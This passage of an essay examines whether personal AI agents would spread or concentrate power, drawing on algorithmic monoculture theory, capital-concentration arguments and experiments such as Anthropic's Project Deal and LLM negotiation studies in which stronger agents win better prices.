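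Meta's planned safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information, though Meta could still replace or withdraw the model the user is talking to. He also says that he should not be the sole decision-maker, and is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. These directors may well catch a reckless release, but Meta remains founder-controlled, and on Means's test control belongs to whoever can choose most of the board.

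Krier's answer to the supplier problem is competition. If switching is very easy, users will abandon any agent that serves its maker at their expense, and suppliers will compete to offer the most loyal one. That should work against an obviously bad agent, but less well against one that slightly favours certain shops or newspapers, because its owner may never notice. Switching also gets harder as an agent learns more about its owner, who, like the translator, may be unable to move the agent's memory to another provider. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, similarly finds that much depends on whether agents work within a single platform or across several.

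Publishing the weights would further reduce the supplier's control. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta is publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and plans to do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. But Zuckerberg promises only "some" open models, so Meta still chooses which ones people can have.

Suppliers matter most in the case that worries Zuckerberg, an AI that can improve itself. He grants that such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of computing power and so outweigh everyone else combined. If the world had 100 units, with 95 serving ordinary people and 5 running the self-improving system, those 5 would do the work of 500 ordinary units, which is 84% of the total. Zuckerberg wants the large majority of intelligence to serve people's own goals, but giving people 95% of the hardware would not achieve that in this case. The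 developers would also have to share the improvements, and they could choose not to.

The newsletter Platformer objects that Zuckerberg has turned AI safety into a question of who has the systems, when it should be about whether anyone can control them. Zuckerberg does discuss keeping control, but he relies heavily on agents checking one another. This is a serious objection to his plan, because giving people agents disperses control only if they can control them.

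### A million agents that decide alike

Agents can also make the same choices without instruction from a supplier. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a system can make decision-makers worse off on average, even if that system is more accurate than the methods it replaced.

In the basic model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants, and chance decides which firm picks first. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human assessor, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The theorem is that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both used human assessors.

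The result requires some conditions on the errors in rankings. Greater accuracy must improve a firm's choices. A firm's first choice must be better on average than its second, even when an independent, equally accurate assessor would choose someone else first. And a firm that picks second must do better if the firm that picked first was less accurate.

In this invented example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. A human assessor ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm does slightly better, with 54%, 28% and 18%. The firm that picks second takes the highest-ranked remaining applicant. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant, averaged over picking first and picking second.

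| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 41.00% | 44.00% |
| Firm uses its own assessor | 39.95% | 41.25% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 41% chance of hiring the good applicant, compared with 41.25% if they had used separate assessors. Sharing the algorithm raises the chance for the firm that picks first from 50% to 54%, but lowers it for the firm that picks second from 32.5% to 28%. A second firm with its own assessor often corrects the first firm's mistake, but if both firms use the algorithm and it ranks the good applicant last, both miss her.

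Owners of personal agents would face the same temptation, since each would want the best model available, however many others had chosen it. But the loss in this example is tiny, and may be modest in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound on the welfare lost in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture. A small average loss can also include a large loss for a few people, such as an applicant whom a shared algorithm wrongly ranks last at every firm in the country.

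To see how much variety a population of agents really has, suppose that *N* agents each estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have the same correlation *r*. The variance of the sum is *N*σ² plus *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r*σ² each. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*

The average of *n* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

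*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, used this kind of comparison to show that a set of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. How much smaller depends mostly on *r*:

| Number of agents | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
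| 1,000 | 91 | 4.98 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

As the population grows, *n* approaches 1/*r*. A million agents with a correlation of 0.2 therefore count as about five independent ones, and adding another billion would make almost no difference.

A correlation of 0.2 between agents would be hard for someone to notice by comparing her agent with a neighbour's. Suppose each agent votes yes or no according to a leaning that is the sum of a part all the agents share and a part of its own, both normally distributed around zero. If the shared part accounts for a fifth of the variance, any two agents agree about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if they were independent. But in a vote of a million agents, the individual parts cancel out, and the majority nearly always follows the shared part.

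The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate and count equally, and that every pair is equally correlated. Real populations would have clusters, such as people who use the same supplier or speak the same language. The formula also concerns errors, so it doesn't count agreement on a correct answer against a population, as when a million agents all advise leaving a flooding town.

An effective number of five does not mean that five people are in control. The shared part may come from a flaw that nobody intended, each owner can still overrule her own agent, and a majority still takes 500,001 owners. But an outsider could exploit the shared part. A supplier could shift it through training, and a fraudster who finds a message that fools one agent may be able to fool most of them. Zuckerberg's wish for several leading developers with different values is therefore an important part of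 his plan. Experiments with many users of the same model can help to measure *r* for real agents.

### Agents of unequal strength

Even if the agents came from many independent suppliers, some would be much stronger than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which people's agents can differ. Availability is whether someone has a working agent. Access to a model is not enough, because an agent also needs software and connections that only a few companies currently provide. Quality covers an agent's reasoning, speed, reliability, tools and disposition. Disposition matters because, for example, an aggressive agent may be good at closing a deal but bad at answering customers. Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once.

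These differences can multiply one another, and some people will also get more out of the same agent because they know how to use it. Sharp and colleagues think that agents differ from earlier technologies because people can delegate whole tasks to them and because agents compete directly with one another. For example, if a landlord buys a better negotiating agent, his tenants may pay more rent.

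Zuckerberg's courtroom example therefore depends on the lawyers being roughly equal, and his auction works against that. Brandtzaeg points out that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power, not need. Suppose a tenant would lose $5,000 if evicted but can spend only $50 on computing power. Her landlord would gain $1,000 from evicting her and can easily bid $500. The landlord gets the extra computing power, although the tenant has more at stake.

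Krier expects such gaps to shrink as costs fall, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. He also proposes public vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power for everyone. The phone comparison works well for quality but poorly for quantity, because a billionaire has no use for a thousand phones but could have a thousand agents search for weaknesses in an opponent's case all night. A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute, its publisher, adds that someone with a stronger agent might cheat the payment system or bribe the officials who enforce the rules.

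Unequal access to AI agents matters less in tasks where there is no opponent. A thousand agents will not fill in a simple tax form much better than one, and Sharp and colleagues expect cheap agents to be good enough for many tasks. Public agents could claim benefits for people who now give up on the paperwork. Sharp and colleagues cite several workplace studies in which AI assistance helped inexperienced staff catch up, but they doubt whether this will continue once agents take over whole jobs. They also cite studies in which a company's strong agent consistently exploited a consumer's weaker one in negotiations. So giving everyone a basic agent could make most people's lives easier but still leave them losing to better-equipped opponents in lawsuits, negotiations and lobbying.

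### Fortunes that compound

People who win such contests can spend their winnings on better agents or invest them, so a small advantage may grow. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a future in which AI and robots can do all the work.

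They argue that capital has needed workers until now. A third hammer, for example, is not much use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were. This limit on inequality would disappear, and the share of income going to the owners of capital would approach 100%.

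Small differences in growth then compound. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows at 5% a year and the other at 7%, after 35 years they will be about 5.5 and 10.7 times their original size. The faster-growing one will make up about 66% of the total, and after a century about 87%. This can happen even if both owners invest equally well, since both could earn 7% while one spends 2% of the fortune every year.

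Giving everyone equally good AI advice would not keep their fortunes from diverging. Trammell and Patel already assume that people with the same budget get equally good investment advice, and in their account the divergence comes from differences in saving and in access to investments. Many fast-growing companies are private, and ordinary savers can't invest in them directly. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house gains little value from automation.

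Trammell and Patel would expect a Gini coefficient for income of perhaps 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth. A coefficient of 0 means that everyone has the same income, and 1 means that one person has all of it. The highest on record for a country is 0.63. Trammell and Patel see a steeply progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to limit inequality in such a world, but they think it would need international coordination because capital can move abroad easily.

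Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but argues that a rise to 100% is a very different claim. He says labour's share would vanish only if machines became perfect substitutes for people, leaving humans no comparative advantage in anything, or if capital grew without limit. Unlimited growth would require the return on capital to stay forever above what investors demand, however much capital accumulates. Scarce land or energy could prevent that, and so could technological progress, because investors need compensation for machines that newer ones soon make obsolete. He thinks capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%, and that taxing capital in such an economy would hurt workers.

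This is a good objection to the extreme forecast, and it weakens the case for the tax more than the worry about control. The two fortunes in the example would diverge even if wages still made up a third of all income. Workers could catch up somewhat by saving part of their wages, but a few people could still come to own most of the chips and robots.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz attacks assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, above all that humans will keep owning the capital and that governments will keep respecting property rights. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would end up with nearly all of it. He also doubts that inequality is bad in itself when everyone is rich, but takes seriously the fear that the wealthy will use their money to gain political power.

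Trammell and Patel write that even if workers lose the power that comes from being needed for production, ordinary people might still have power because they could cause destruction. They hope society could preserve enough of this power to give people a say without endangering the world. But AI that lets ordinary people threaten the rich would also arm the few who want to cause mass death.

### Companies and states have agents too

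Zuckerberg and Krier hope that personal agents will help people stand up to large institutions. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit asks whether the institutions will have agents too. "Gradual disempowerment" is the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more work and decisions. Kulveit supposes, for illustration, that people now have 60% of the agency in the world, companies 20% and states 20%. He thinks it would be strange to expect every person to get a loyal AI while AI developers and the American government get none.

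If agents made everyone ten times as capable, these shares would stay the same. If they made people three times as capable and companies and states ten times, the original 60, 20 and 20 would become 180, 200 and 200. People's share would fall to 31%, even though each person could do three times as much. The multipliers are invented, but the calculation shows why an agent that makes its owner feel more powerful may not make her more powerful relative to anyone else.

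Kulveit expects institutions to gain more from AI than individuals. Companies now rely on their employees to do the thinking, so in some disputes a member of the public faces only the best person inside the company, whom she may be able to outwit. A company that runs on AI can pay for more thinking, and her cheap model would probably face an expensive one. Companies also lose a lot of information as it passes between employees. AI systems could share it far more easily, so automation may remove a weakness of large organisations that individuals don't share.

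He thinks coordination would remain a problem even if a company's agents were individually no better than anyone else's. A company can give all its agents the same aim, whereas a million personal agents serve people who want different things. This is Hansmann's problem of owners with divergent interests, on a much larger scale.

One commenter replies that personal agents could also coordinate, and much better than human negotiators, provided that their owners share values. Companies would then not have all the coordination power. For example, the agents of Krier's 10,000 residents could sign conditional pledges, under which each resident pays $31 only if enough others do, so that nobody pays for a campaign that fails.

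The reply is persuasive for disputes like the one over the factory, where the residents all suffer the same harm and mostly need an easy way to act together. Agents help less when the residents disagree, as people do in much of politics. If half of them work at the factory, faster communication won't make them all want the same thing, and the company can offer the workers' agents a separate deal.

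Another commenter asks why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their shareholders, who are people too. This is a fair challenge to counting companies as separate from humans. A gain for companies would be a gain for people if everyone owned an equal share of every company and could direct its managers. But stock ownership is very unequal, and small shareholders rarely control managers. AI agents might give them more control by voting their shares and organising campaigns cheaply.

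To coordinate, millions of agents also need a common way of finding one another and recording promises, and whoever runs that service could decide which coalitions can form. If Meta ran it, people would need Meta's permission to organise against large companies like Meta. Another reader at the Cosmos Institute predicts bottlenecks as bargaining grows and recommends placing fairly large institutions between individuals and the market. These could act for many people at once, as trade unions do.

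Kulveit still wants people to have agents because he thinks they would help at the margin, but he concludes that people also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. One commenter describes a version in which a government gives every citizen an equally powerful agent, which the citizen can adjust to their own values, and the agents debate under fixed rules in a kind of enormous parliament. The commenter would ban stronger private agents because the wealthy and the reckless would otherwise pull ahead. This scheme would remove most of the inequality between citizens but make the government the sole supplier of everyone's agent.

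## Experiments: people represented by unequal agents

Researchers can test whether unequal agents produce unequal results by giving people agents of different strengths and comparing their deals. Anthropic has done this with its own staff, using agents that made deals over the staff's belongings. Most other experiments use invented buyers and sellers, which allows thousands of negotiations but leaves out real owners, who might notice that they are getting worse deals and change agents.

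### A market with two grades of agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market the company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. The answers became the instructions for that volunteer's agent, also Claude, which had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office's chat system without consulting the volunteers.

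Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The volunteers didn't know that the models differed or which market would count. Only one market counted, and all its agents used Opus. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so nobody actually lost money by having the weaker model.

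The same people offered the same goods in every market, so Anthropic could compare how a given person or object fared with each model. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
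| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so a couple of dollars was a sizeable difference. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

The two price effects nearly cancel out, so on these estimates an Opus agent selling to an Opus agent would get only 23 cents more than a Haiku agent selling to a Haiku agent. The price benefit of a better agent therefore came almost entirely at the expense of the person on the other side. The additional deals may have been a real gain for both parties, or they may just have replaced deals that other people's agents would have made.

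Anthropic notes that the price estimates could be too high if Opus agents were also better at spotting good opportunities. The estimates would then overstate the agents' haggling skill, but this would hardly matter to the owner, since finding a keen buyer is part of an agent's job.

### Owners who did not notice

Afterwards the volunteers rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side. Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku.

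Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with worse agents might not realise they are worse off. The fairness ratings support that, but the 28 rankings are weak evidence. An ordinary significance test would have detected a preference for Opus only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred it. Even if 70% of all such people preferred Opus, the test would miss that preference about half the time with a sample this small.

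On the other hand, the volunteers had an unusually good chance to notice. Anthropic showed them their results from all four markets side by side, whereas the owner of a personal agent normally sees only the deal she got. If she pays $14 for a lamp worth $20 to her, she will reasonably call the deal fair, and she cannot know that a better agent would have paid $12.

The experiment also shows how much a supplier can decide. Anthropic gave some people a weaker model and told them only after the survey. That is normal in an experiment, but a supplier could do the same to save computing power or favour some customers, and never tell the people given the weaker model.

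There are good reasons not to generalise from the prices. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents. They were trading with colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice for that reason. Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive, so the gap could be larger among strangers or companies. It also supplied all the agents and has a commercial interest in showing that its better model is worth having. The stakes were small, and everyone started with the same $100. Nobody could use their winnings to buy a better agent for a second round, so the experiment did not directly test whether an advantage grows.

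### Dividing a fixed sum or a larger one

Tests on invented customers can cover more models and larger purchases. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over the prices of real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Each side could gain money only at the other's expense.

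The seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, was selling, the best and worst buyers got discounts that differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was buying, its discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on which model was selling. On a $1,000 laptop, those differences are $26 and $149. In Project Deal, the effects for buyers and sellers were nearly equal, so the asymmetry may depend on the set-up. If it holds in real shops, personal agents would have limited influence over the prices people pay, because people mostly buy from companies and companies choose the seller's model.

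To study losses, Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as a strong agent and three other models, including GPT-3.5, as weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed, using two strong agents as the baseline. Weak sellers made much larger concessions to a strong buyer. This comparison leaves out failed negotiations, and tough bargaining can lose deals. OpenAI's o3 was the best at holding its price as a seller and at getting discounts as a buyer, but it closed fewer deals than average.

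Some agents also lost money through mistakes. Buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and sellers' agents sold below cost. Agents with generous budgets settled sooner, despite instructions to get the lowest price, so an owner who gives her agent a bigger budget may pay more for the same thing.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied bargaining in which the deal affects the two sides' joint profit. In 9,840 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over both the size of an order and the payment for it. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make and the buyer resells it for $60, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. High demand averages 80 units, with a standard deviation of 10. In that case, an order of 80 gives an expected joint profit of about $2,160, compared with about $1,795 for an order of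 60, so an agent that secures the larger order adds about $365 without taking it from the other side.

When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the strongest tier of models obtained 98.9% of the possible joint profit and the weakest tier 91.0%. The weakest tier also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although both agents were instructed to refuse such contracts. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero in the strongest. Nearly all the loss-making contracts came from two older models that don't work through a problem before answering.

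But a larger joint profit did not prevent the weaker model from getting a smaller share. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller, weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2% of the joint profit. When they swapped roles, GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer. As the seller, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average, while GPT-5-mini averaged $680.

A model's strength poorly predicted whether it would win against a model from another supplier. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to the other two companies' best models. Stronger models also did not divide the profit more evenly. The table shows the buyer's share when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

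| Supplier | Strongest model | Middle model | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

The models did reduce one kind of inequality, the disadvantage of being in a hurry. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting another round. In theory, a buyer in a great hurry who faces a patient seller should get about 13% of the profit, but buyers in that position got 40%. When the seller was in a hurry, the buyer got 71% instead of the predicted 91%. All nine models, strong and weak, produced splits closer to even than the theory predicts. Being in a hurry still reduced a side's share. In the trials with the two GPT models, it moved the division by about 40 points, while swapping the models' roles moved it by about 17. A tenant who must find a home by Friday would therefore be at a disadvantage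 even with an agent as good as the landlord's.

The two studies can be reconciled because they gave agents different tasks. Zhu and colleagues' agents haggled over a single price, so a better agent could do little except move money from one side to the other or avoid a mistake. Liang and Xu's agents could also improve the deal itself. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested agents on 160 negotiation tasks and found that they reached agreement easily but had independent difficulties with getting the most value out of a deal and with dividing it fairly. So better agents may well make an economy richer without making its bargains any fairer.

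### The same model with different owners

People's agents would still differ if everyone had the same model, because people also have to tell their agents what they want. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) kept the model fixed and let different people write its instructions. According to notes on Imas's 2025 talk of the same name, the agents bargained to buy or sell cars. Poor instructions set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, while good ones gave much richer guidance. The agents did not know who had written their instructions, but the writers' gender and personality still predicted a substantial part of the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from bargaining between humans. Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and see it as a new source of inequality.

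In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for this difference, Anthropic found no significant benefit from asking for aggressive bargaining, and buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. Anthropic acknowledges the tension with Imas, Lee and Misra's result.

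One possible explanation is that Claude interviewed the volunteers and wrote instructions from their answers, which could have helped people who would have written poor ones. "Be aggressive" is also a very crude instruction. By contrast, telling an agent how costly delay is changes when it should accept an offer, and this information had a large effect in Liang and Xu's experiment.

Interviews can leave an agent with a poor idea of what its owner wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices had a five-minute chat about their taste in reading, then sent agents to trade books for them. Each person also ranked ten books. The agent agreed with its owner about which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic then re-ran the markets dozens of times and found that the choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions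 did. But it attributed the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about their owners. Even if a stronger agent negotiates a better price, it can still choose a book its owner doesn't want.

### Gains for people who did not delegate

A good negotiator can also help the people she negotiates with. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with a different form of AI help in each game. An "Advisor" suggested moves, a "Coach" commented on the player's own ideas, and a "Delegate" acted for the player. All three forms used the same model, and everyone in a group had access to the same form. On each turn, a player could use the AI or act alone.

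The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Suppose a red chip is worth 10 cents to Ana and 30 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 30 cents to Ana and 10 cents to Ben. If Ana gives Ben a red chip for a green one, each gains 20 cents. But neither knows the other's values, so they can easily miss such a trade.

The groups' total earnings rose significantly only when they had the Delegate. Even players who did not use it earned 21.6% more, because the Delegate proposed better trades for everyone to choose from. With the Advisor and the Coach, people often changed or ignored the AI's proposals and went back to trading much as they would have alone. Yet 44% of players liked the Advisor best, and only 19% chose the Delegate.

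This is good evidence against assuming that an agent must exploit whoever lacks one. It applies less well to a world with unequal agents, because every player could use an equally good Delegate, and some chose not to. The game also protected people who acted alone, since they could reject any trade and keep their chips, whereas someone who needs a job or a flat often has to accept what is offered.

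### From cheaper purchases to concentrated wealth

Suppose a household negotiates purchases worth $10,000 a year and its agent gets prices 12% lower than a weaker agent would, which is about the buyer's advantage in Project Deal as a share of the average price. The household saves $1,200 a year. If it invests all of that at 5%, it will have about $108,000 after 35 years.

It would not concentrate wealth very much, though. If two households each start with $100,000 invested at 5%, and only one has the better agent and adds the yearly $1,200, that household has about $660,000 after 35 years and the other has about $552,000. However long they continue, the richer household never has more than 1.24 times as much as the other, because the yearly saving stays the same while both fortunes grow.

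For the gap to keep widening in proportion, the advantage has to grow with the fortune. Let *a* be the advantage as a fraction of each deal's value, *v* the value of an owner's negotiated deals each year as a fraction of her fortune, and *s* the share of the gain that she saves. A better agent then raises the growth rate of her fortune by

*a* × *v* × *s*

With *a* = 12% and all of the gain saved, she needs to negotiate deals worth a sixth of her fortune every year for it to grow two percentage points faster than the fortune of someone with a weaker agent. In the earlier example of compounding fortunes, the same gap, between 5% and 7% growth, gave one owner 87% of the total after a century. If she saves only half of the gain, the deals must be worth a third of her fortune.

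Someone who lives off a portfolio of shares negotiates far too little for this. A property dealer or a retailer could easily negotiate enough, since they turn over their capital several times a year. But for a retailer that buys stock worth four times its capital every year, the formula gives an extra 48 percentage points of annual growth. No retailer could sustain that, because competitors with equally good agents would offer its suppliers better terms. So competitors must also go a long time without access to an equally good agent.

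The advantage must also persist when the stakes are larger. An owner who stands to lose 12% on a $400,000 house would lose $48,000, so she has a strong reason to find a better agent if she knows hers is weak. She has almost no reason to do so for a $12 purchase. Unequal agents are therefore most likely to concentrate wealth where one large company makes millions of small deals with people who never find out what a better agent would have got them. None of the experiments in this section tested this. A useful experiment would let participants keep their winnings over many rounds and spend them on better models.

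### A guaranteed agent for everyone

One remedy is to guarantee everyone a reasonably good agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that citizens are entitled to an agent as a matter of justice because it helps them pursue almost any goal. They leave open how good this agent should be, and whether a government should provide it or subsidise private ones. *Private Again* (2026), a legal paper about agents that hide their owners' identities from sellers who might discriminate, suggests that large platforms could also be required to offer free agents. It compares such agents to free internet access in public libraries and, as a closer parallel, to *Gideon v. Wainwright*, the 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court gave poor defendants the right to a lawyer.

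The comparison with lawyers also points to a weakness, because a poor defendant has a right to a lawyer but not to one as good as the prosecutor. A basic agent would similarly protect people from bad mistakes more than from better opponents. Going by Liang and Xu's results, replacing the weakest models with mid-tier ones would eliminate nearly all the loss-making contracts. But GPT-5-mini, one of those mid-tier models, still did worse than GPT-5.2. Haiku, too, was good enough to satisfy its users, but they paid more than they would have with Opus.

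The standard would also have to keep rising. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's study came from the previous generation, so an adequate agent can become a weak one within a few years without changing. A government could avoid part of this expense by requiring simple checks outside the model, such as a payment system that refuses any purchase over the owner's budget. Such checks would prevent some of the worst losses even with a cheap agent, but wouldn't help anyone get a better price.

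A guaranteed agent might also leave its users dependent on whoever provides it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) recommends public AI models and affordable computing power so that small companies can build agents that work for their users instead of for a platform. This would give people a choice of supplier, though the public models would have to remain nearly as good as the best private ones to be much use in a hard negotiation.

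*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes equalising agents' budgets rather than the agents themselves. Everyone would start with the same amount to spend in a market where their agents bid for shared resources according to how much their owners wanted them. This would prevent the rich from simply outbidding everyone else, as they could in Zuckerberg's auction. But equal budgets would not be enough on their own. Everyone in Project Deal had the same $100, and the people with the better model still got better prices.

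### Matching agents of similar strength

Another remedy is to certify agents by capability and let them negotiate only with others at a similar level. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, mention both this and a guaranteed basic service, but don't expect an easy solution.

The first difficulty is measuring strength. Qwen3-Max and Gemini-3-Pro would probably have got the same certificate in 2026, as each was its company's best model. Yet when Qwen3-Max sold to Gemini-3-Pro, it kept only 21% of the profit. Certifiers would have to test agents against one another, as both buyer and seller, and repeat the tests whenever a supplier updated its model. Owners could also cheat by having a stronger agent tell a certified weak one what to say.

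Matching also reduces the number of people one can trade with. Project Deal's 69 volunteers formed 2,346 possible pairs. Splitting them into groups of 34 and 35 would leave 1,156 pairs, and a person whose only interested buyer was in the other group would sell nothing. Weaker agents would also lose the good proposals that stronger ones make. In *Choose Your Agent*, such proposals helped players who acted alone. And in many of the most important negotiations, people can't choose their partner. A tenant who already lives in a flat, for example, has to negotiate with its landlord even if the landlord has a stronger agent.

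If a landlord has a stronger agent than a tenant, a regulator could require both to use copies of the same model, but the result could still be lopsided. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer got 91% of the profit when both sides used Qwen3-Max and 38% when both used GPT-5.2. Whoever chose the model would therefore largely decide whether tenants or landlords came out ahead.

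## Experiments: many users, the same model

If a tenant and a landlord use copies of the same model, neither has a stronger agent, but both may get the same bad advice. In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, an essay for the American think tank Brookings, Ahn (2026), who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, predicts a significant increase in "algorithmic diversity" as people adapt personal AI on their own devices to their own data and habits. If every investment firm relied on one central model, a single blind spot could destabilise the whole market, whereas firms with differently adapted systems would follow different strategies.

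Ahn offers no measurements, and he accepts that the core abilities of personal AI will still come from central training. His prediction therefore depends on how much a personal layer changes the behaviour of a shared core, which experiments can test.

The results are easy to misread because agents can behave alike for different reasons. Suppose a thousand people have their agents sell the same type of used car, and every agent asks for $9,000. The agents may ask the same price simply because they run on the same model, which is only similar output. Each agent may instead be avoiding a discount because it expects the others to cut their prices too, which is coordinated action. Or the supplier may have changed the model so that it asks for more, which is direction by a supplier. Buyers see the same price in all three cases, but only the third involves someone choosing it for all thousand owners.

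### Different models with the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that both failed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set, where most questions had nine wrong answers, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Someone who switches to another supplier's best model may therefore gain less independence than she expects.

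Counting suppliers can also be misleading. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. In some cases the models agreed because the question itself was flawed, so their shared answer wasn't really an error.

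Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, any number of such models would be equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent ones. This estimate is probably too low because the study measured each error as the distance from a human rating, so a mistake by the human rater counts as a mistake that all the models share. If the rater's errors were as large as the models' errors, even independent models would show a correlation of 0.5.

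A simulation with the same résumés gave more encouraging results for model diversity. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model and got the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Random ranking would have reduced this to 0.3%, but firms shouldn't aim for that figure, because competent firms should reject some of the same people. Using different models therefore helped many applicants, though the twenty firms still excluded about as many people as five or six firms choosing at random would have.

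People who check their agent's advice against other people's agents may get less reassurance than they think. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. On questions that several models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the 15 models were independent and each was right 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right 95% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so seeing all 15 answers would help a lawyer who could recognise the correct one, but not a client who could only count votes.

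These tests all show similar output. The models answered separately and had no reason to match one another, and no supplier told them to agree.

### Similar answers to open questions

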